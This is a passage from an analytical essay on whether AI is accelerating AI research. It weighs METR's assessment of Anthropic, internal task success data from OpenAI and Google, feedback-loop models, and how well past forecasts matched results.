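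An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. But people have worked on the speedrun for so long that few easy gains are left, so the result may understate what agents can do on newer problems.

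### Naam's argument that the loop is five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which means a G of 0.1 to 0.2. With Cunningham and colleagues' other values and a one-third weight for labour, that range corresponds to a labour uplift of about 2x to 4x since early 2025. His estimate is therefore reasonable if one accepts those values, although Greenblatt's lower uplift would widen the gap to a self-sustaining loop and a higher r would narrow it.

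Naam also relies on evidence that greater use of AI has so far produced little extra research. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, the number of experiments would rise with roughly the tenth root of AI use, so doubling it would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But a count of experiments doesn't measure improvements in their quality, and researchers also use AI for other work. A lack of compute may also have limited the number of experiments, in which case the figures are better evidence of how well AI labour can substitute for compute than of how useful that labour is.

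The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion with a different approach. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because r can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find.

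The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposing case, though he discusses what AI will soon be able to do rather than Naam's estimate. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because computers could check its answers. Once AI matches the best researchers, he expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, by working faster and without breaks. With a one-third weight for labour, 50 times the labour multiplies research effort by 3.7, and with Kwa's middle α by 2.3. Companies could also run many more AI researchers than they now have human ones, which would increase the gain.

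Whether the loop can become five to ten times stronger depends on how automation changes research. In Kwa's equations, G is proportional to the share of tasks automated, so raising that share from 40% to nearly 100% makes G only 2.5 times larger. In Forethought's model, full automation changes this relationship, because doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of researchers. G would equal r if only labour mattered, but a third of r if labour had a one-third weight and experimental compute stayed fixed. With r between 1 and 2, the second case gives a G of 0.3 to 0.7. For software alone to sustain acceleration, automated researchers would also have to get more from each experiment than people do, by choosing better experiments or learning more from the results.

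## What data from inside the laboratories show

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to estimate AI's effect on AI research from staff surveys and the scores of released models. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their agents complete real research tasks. METR concluded that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, but the agents at OpenAI and Google still failed more than one time in five on tasks that take a person half an hour.

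### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3x or 3x. Its staff disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project came to this view. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November.

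Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, the history of its gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews did not cover the most sensitive topics. Zvi, who quotes METR's list of data, says METR got most of what it requested.

The main figure METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

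Unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that these models make it hard to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. They are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model.

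The comparison period starts at about the time progress sped up across the industry, so Anthropic's acceleration comes on top of that earlier one. But METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate was 20% higher, the 1.9x acceleration would fall to 1.6x. Part of the gain may also have come from catching up with competitors. Growth in the industry's best scores has sped up by only about 1.2x, judging by Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's version of it. METR's result is therefore good evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

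The AECI also emphasises tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may make progress look faster than it is on other work. But METR thinks the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects. Model 2 may be an example. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress at the usual pace. Yet it scored well above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

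### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Suppose the AECI had been rising by 15 points a year and each doubling of training compute added 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the ECI. Raising the pace 1.9-fold would then take three extra doublings of compute a year. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing 32-fold a year, and METR could hardly have missed that change in the company's records.

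Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have other causes, such as more staff, more experiments or better data. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

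If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2x. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x implies an AI effect of between 1.2x and 2.1x. The lower end matches Todd's estimate for April, so METR's range does not rule out a small effect.

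The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute more of the acceleration to greater inputs. According to Naam's summary of their work in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much of it AI caused. The two accounts overlap because a company that runs more AI agents also spends more. Separating them would require knowing how much of the additional money went on running agents and how much on people, experiments and data.

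In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

### How far outsiders can check the result

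METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover much of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), they also cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current pace. METR could still state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

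Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable ground for withholding technical methods, but withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking the cause of the acceleration, the most disputed part of the result. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

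Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published, so it had a commercial interest in how people saw its progress. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but they give it access and tokens for its work, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A better reason to take the finding seriously is that the METR team had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because diminishing returns and the need for more compute meant that other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. The team changed their minds because of the internal evidence, but readers of the public report cannot judge whether that evidence justified the change.

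Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Under this separate arrangement, METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

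### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly during 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5x in September. Neither figure is strictly comparable with METR's 1.9x, which measures progress against an earlier period and so includes the effects of causes other than AI.

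METR said that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised the February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

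Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its AI, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In share-sale documents filed in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

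Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which rates AI's role in each kind of research work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

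Two data points can support very different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. Todd extrapolates that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-complete automation is plausible at the end of that year. The index may also exaggerate how suddenly AI improved, because a small gain in reliability can move many kinds of work from AL3 to AL4 at once. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

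Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued in July that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every model he considered. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa's assumption about the code is the weak point, since agents can easily write more lines than a person would need for the same job.

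### Why twice the progress could mean ten times the labour

Cotra estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become for overall progress to double. If better algorithms and more training compute each account for half of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before for the total to double. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, they must contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x, which also allows for uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup.

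She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally in the search for better algorithms, which corresponds to α = 0.5 in Kwa's equation. Making algorithmic progress m times as fast through labour alone would then take m² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much for m between 2 and 3.

The required uplift then grows, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. If software efficiency is already twice what it would have been without AI, and β is 0.3, labour has to become another 1.5 times as productive to maintain the new pace. Cotra settles on an uplift of about 10x today, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day.

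The comparison with the staff polls adds little support, since METR gave those polls very little weight. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on α. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5x requires a labour uplift of 14x at Kwa's highest value of α, 0.35, and nearly 80x at his middle value. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have claimed anything like 80x. If AI did cause most of the acceleration, this is a further sign that Kwa gives labour too little weight.

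The automation index is hard to reconcile with an uplift of 10x, at least for August. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no human time, people would have had to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. Claude may have been leading much more of the work by October, when staff were using stronger internal models, but Anthropic's published figures don't show whether it was.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

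Naam thinks the measurements from inside OpenAI and Google undermine forecasts based on time horizons. OpenAI first published monthly success rates for its agents in September, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering a single period, with Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, Google's agents could handle tasks that take a person about nine minutes, and OpenAI's could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools.

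He compares these lengths with the time horizons that the companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would imply on METR's tasks. The implied horizons are about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long.

Some of the gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the field may finish up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures reflect expert time, this difference explains a factor of ten and leaves a factor of three or four. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the remaining gap equals six or seven months of progress.

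An 80% horizon is also easily distorted when the work is messy. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at roughly two hours, or about eight times their 80% horizon. Because their success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer, a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If one more task in ten were impossible for reasons unrelated to its length, the measured 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to about five. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this, but GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon on METR's tasks, a working week, is still nearly 20 times OpenAI's two hours.

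Naam's evidence about growth is more damaging to the forecasts. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. If the gap between test tasks and real work is widening, the trend on test tasks exaggerates how fast AI is improving at research, whereas a constant gap would only make the predicted events happen later. However, four months is a short period, and OpenAI updated its method in November.

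The AI Futures Project's forecasters already allow for some gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real ones, and Naam credits them with saying that performance on real tasks could lag. Kokotajlo requires a one-year horizon for an Automated Coder, far longer than most individual coding jobs, which leaves room for test tasks to be tidier than real ones. That allowance would be too small if the gap kept growing. Kinniment and colleagues give some reason to expect the gap to persist, because none of the evaluations that AI models designed in their November tests was useful to METR's staff.

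Still, an agent that is unreliable on its own can save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour, an agent succeeds at it 60% of the time, and checking the agent's work takes six minutes. Trying the agent first reduces the average time to 30 minutes, so the researcher gets twice as much done, even though the agent falls well short of an 80% standard. METR's interviewees said that AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people in this way, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

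A tenfold gain is much harder to achieve with unreliable agents. In the same example, checking alone takes a tenth of the original hour, so the agent would have to succeed every time. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against Cotra's estimate of labour uplift than against METR's estimate of overall progress. However, the data come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Anthropic's internal agents may be better, or its researchers may use them differently.

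### What METR's result says about the feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that, after the assessment, he expects AI to automate all AI research considerably sooner, because it is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks it only moderately more likely than before that progress will keep accelerating afterwards without more compute.

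Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks capability affects labour much more strongly than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in research labour.

METR's finding counts against the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, which holds that extra labour adds almost nothing to total research effort unless compute grows faster too. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so the strict view is wrong if AI labour was the cause. Compute could still become the limit later, and Davidson always considered that version of the argument more plausible. A company with a fixed stock of chips would also be unable to use algorithms that work only in larger training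 runs.

He only slightly revised his view of the last step, from research effort to capability. Some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came because progress had become easier rather than because companies put in more effort. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to give this explanation more weight, since something else must account for it.

METR's figures also give a rough estimate of Cunningham and colleagues' loop strength (G). If Anthropic's pace had levelled off at 1.7 times what it would be without AI, the formula 1/(1−G) would put G at about 0.4. That is two to four times Naam's September estimate, but G would still have to be about two and a half times as large for the loop to sustain itself. The true value could be higher, because AI's contribution has grown quickly and its full effect takes time to appear.

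METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived. Cotra argues that, on a naive extrapolation in which each speedup leads to the next, superintelligence would follow within a year. That extrapolation requires the feedback loop to keep getting stronger. Davidson thinks progress may or may not keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, he says, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could handle that.

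### The forecasts of November

On 10 November, in response to the new evidence, the AI Futures Project judged that the acceleration of AI research was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI better than the best people at every part of AI research, to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, had been November 2027.

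The size of the lead depends on which METR figure one uses. The table converts METR's estimates to AI 2027's multiplier, which covers only algorithmic progress, or half of the total, and assumes throughout that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| Anthropic's pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | AI's effect on overall progress | AI's effect on algorithmic progress | When AI 2027 reaches that effect |
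|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.5x | early 2026 |
| 2x | 1.7x | 2.3x | around the start of 2027 |
| 3x | 2.1x | 3.3x | after January 2027 |

METR's central estimate puts Anthropic two or three months ahead of the scenario in October 2026. If AI caused the entire acceleration, it would be speeding up algorithmic progress by 3x, a level the scenario reaches in January 2027. A five-month lead would therefore require a higher estimate of the acceleration or other evidence. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic would be more than six months behind the scenario.

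This lead is compatible with the group's calculation by August that overall progress was running at about 0.75x the scenario's pace. That figure averages progress since April 2025 across several quantities, including company valuations and time horizons, while the November comparison covers only AI research. A five-month lead in October means that research acceleration covered 23 months of the scenario in 18 months, a pace of about 1.3x. If this category made up one fifth of the average and had previously scored 0.5x, raising it to 1.3x would lift the average from 0.75x to only 0.91x.

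The August grading also came before METR's results, when outsiders knew much less about Anthropic's unreleased models. AI's contribution may have grown substantially between April and October, so research could have been behind schedule for most of that period and ahead by the end.

Time horizons are still behind the scenario's. Todd used the AECI to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, much longer than earlier projections from METR's measurements. Even if that is their 80% horizon and it doubles every 3.6 months, it would not reach 120 hours, the scenario's level for the end of 2026, until about May 2027. If both estimates are right, AI began to speed up research substantially at a shorter horizon than the scenario assumed.

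The forecast date therefore depends more on AI's effect on labour. In the AI Futures Project's simple uplift formula, with Kokotajlo's settings, an uplift of 10x in October 2026 would lead to an Automated Coder in March 2027. An uplift of 5x would lead to one in September 2027, and 3x would lead to one in February 2028.

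## Whether the models did better than trend lines and expert forecasts

A takeoff model's feedback loop improves a forecast only if the model predicts better than methods without one, such as extending a recent trend or asking experts. For 2025 and 2026, extending the fast trend of 2024 worked well. Most experts expected less progress than occurred. AI 2027 predicted much longer time horizons than METR has measured, but it did better in predicting that AI would noticeably speed up AI research during 2026.

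### The survey for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
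|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (expert level = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
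| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were very close to the actual results on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The RE-Bench forecast may have been slightly low, because the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tested.

Forecasters expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, but they rose by 47. Epoch AI suggests that many respondents relied on their sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from past scores, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by only nine points, short of the 16 that forecasters expected. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, since estimates at the time put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests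 in at least 16% of the benchmark, which makes that explanation more plausible.

Revenue was the largest miss. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value. The companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which even from that base would have given at most about $19 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold. Extrapolating each company's own growth would have been more accurate, but it required assuming that Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year.

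AI 2027 came closer, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario was published about four months after the survey opened, so newer figures were available. AI-driven research doesn't change its trends until 2027, so its forecast was better because of good extrapolation, with almost no contribution from the feedback loop.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but scored about the same overall. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high for almost every benchmark and far too low for revenue, which she had put at $17 billion.

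### Experts and superforecasters on 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The institute surveyed the three groups between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Their median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

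On 8 May METR published a time horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which is more exact than the four hours Naam read from the chart. The forecasters had therefore allowed for almost no further progress in the remaining seven months of the year. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from April, it would reach about 16 hours by the end of December. That is nearly five times the expert median and less than a seventh of the 120 hours in AI 2027's timelines model.

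The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters gave even odds of one by 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would have passed that point around September 2026, before either date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes an earlier tournament in which participants also underestimated AI benchmark scores, superforecasters most of all.

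Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and reached a similar conclusion. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

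| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | about $65 billion |
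| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | claimed in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

If the mathematical result holds up, every forecast in the table was too cautious. The largest misses were in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and revenue and the use of AI at work also exceeded the forecasts. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

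Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equal, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts improved. Neither correction required any assumption about AI speeding up AI research.

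### Extending METR's trend from early 2025

In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of one hour. A forecaster could have extended METR's trend from there using the seven-month doubling time since 2019 or the roughly four-month one since 2024. The table compares these two extrapolations with a curve on which the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. That curve simplifies the path the AI Futures Project's forecasters favour.

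| Date and model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 10.5 hours | about 12 hours |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 4 hours | 11 hours | 17 hours | at least 16 hours |
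| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 hours | 27 hours | 69 hours | about 40 hours |
| December 2026 | 8.8 hours | 45 hours | 190 hours | |

The seven-month trend falls below METR's confidence interval for each of the first three models, so the record rules it out. The other two paths lie inside all three intervals. If the working week Faisal reports means 40 hours, the value for Astra is about midway between those two paths' predictions in proportional terms, but a rounded figure from a news report is too imprecise to show which path is better.

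AI 2027 was further off than the trend lines. Naam points out that its published chart showed AI reaching 80% reliability by November 2026 on tasks that take people months. He calculates that, for real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, the scenario overestimates the length AI can handle by more than a hundredfold. Straight lines through METR's data also overestimate that length, but by less.

Trend lines also predicted better than the older models. Before 2023, spending on the largest training runs had tripled each year, and most estimates showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years. Together with Davidson's own figure for chip prices, these trends imply that effective compute would grow 5x to 8x a year. It has since grown 8.6x to 13x a year, while Davidson's projected path averaged 2.8x. GATE's default run, which its developers never offered as a forecast, put AI investment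 in 2025 about 60 times too high.

Choosing the right trend was still difficult. Cotra calculated that METR's trend since 2019 implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January she raised this to a median of 24 hours, in case the recent pace continued, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. A month later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her median was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon will be about 85 hours at the end of the year.

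### What Anthropic's prediction required

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked out what would have to happen before then by compressing the sequence of events in AI 2027 to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

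| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | many months |
| December 2026 | full automation | all research engineering |

AI would then automate the rest of AI research in February 2027. Greenblatt gave the whole prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress far faster than existing trends. He expected December 2026 to roughly match the table's entry for March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast.

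The speedups are hard to score. In April, Greenblatt estimated 1.6x for Anthropic, slightly behind the path, while staff reported 4x. By October, Cotra estimated a labour gain of about 10x. That would be ahead of the path, but her figure covers all researchers and depends heavily on her assumptions.

Greenblatt guessed that AI's horizon on a company's own engineering tasks was about half its horizon on METR's tasks, which would give GPT-6 Astra about 20 hours. OpenAI's data imply only about two hours. Both are far below the many months that the path required by September. Greenblatt would call Anthropic's prediction false if AI obviously can't do such work by July 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction's final date.

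Greenblatt's trend-based forecasts were too low as well. He had extrapolated METR's horizons to 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview reached both in April. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 25% to 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), then raised it to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

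He made the second revision after models turned out stronger than he had expected and after his own trials on very large programming projects. He had thought AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas would be about four times its horizon on METR's suite, but by March 2026 he put the ratio at around 20. He still found AI's judgment poor and thought it was improving much more slowly.

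### Why a straight line can't confirm the feedback loop

While AI contributes little to research, models with and without feedback make almost the same predictions. Suppose time horizons would double every four months without AI's help, and AI makes algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress, the total pace rises by 10%. After a year, the horizon is 9.8 times as long instead of eight times. This 23% difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

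The AI Futures Model's agreement with METR's trend is even weaker evidence, because the forecasters use METR's measurements to set the model's parameters, as Lifland and colleagues explain. A steady trend could also have very different causes. Companies may be adding people and chips at a steady rate while AI contributes nothing, or AI's growing help may be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

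In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one reply said that clearly faster-than-exponential growth in METR's time horizons would justify much shorter timelines. But Cotra describes how this could happen without AI improving AI research. People can divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each, so AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by splitting them up. Greenblatt thinks horizons are already growing faster than exponentially on easily checked software tasks, because AI can keep testing its work and correcting its mistakes.

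Some forecasters said in advance what would change their minds. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold. Their median estimates would rise to 20.5% and 18%, respectively, if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Neither group thought that AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change their estimates much. AI passed the expert level on RE-Bench in 2025, but its results on open-ended work have been much weaker.

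A change in the relationship between inputs and progress would distinguish the two kinds of model more directly. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, and each doubling of either adds 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index would then rise by 16 points a year. If compute growth slowed to twofold and software efficiency continued to grow threefold, the index would rise by under 12 points. If it still rose by 16, software efficiency would have to be growing sixfold. AI's contribution would be the best explanation for that faster growth, unless companies had also sped up their hiring or their spending on experiments and data.

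METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to this test so far, because progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. Greater spending on other inputs may explain part of the acceleration. AI 2027 had predicted a 1.9x research uplift for the end of the year, while Greenblatt and METR's own team had expected only a modest acceleration. The scenario did better than expert judgment on this point, and a straight line through public models would have missed the change.

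## Which parameters the record constrains

The record of 2023 to 2026 shows fairly well how fast compute, investment and time horizons grew. It gives much weaker evidence about how strongly AI research responds to extra labour, and hardly any about how much effective compute AI would need to do all cognitive work.

The table lists the parameters from best determined to worst. "Before" is the range modellers and forecasters used before the relevant data arrived, and "now" is the range consistent with the evidence up to November 2026. The two ranges for r are Forethought's from 2025 and a newer one that Tadepalli calculated from recent data in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

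| Parameter | Range before | Range now | Data responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025, as a share of world output | 0.2% to 24% | 0.4% to 0.8% | Company accounts |
| Growth of training compute | 2.5x to 4x a year | 3x to 5x a year | Outside estimates for the largest training runs |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 5 months | METR's tests |
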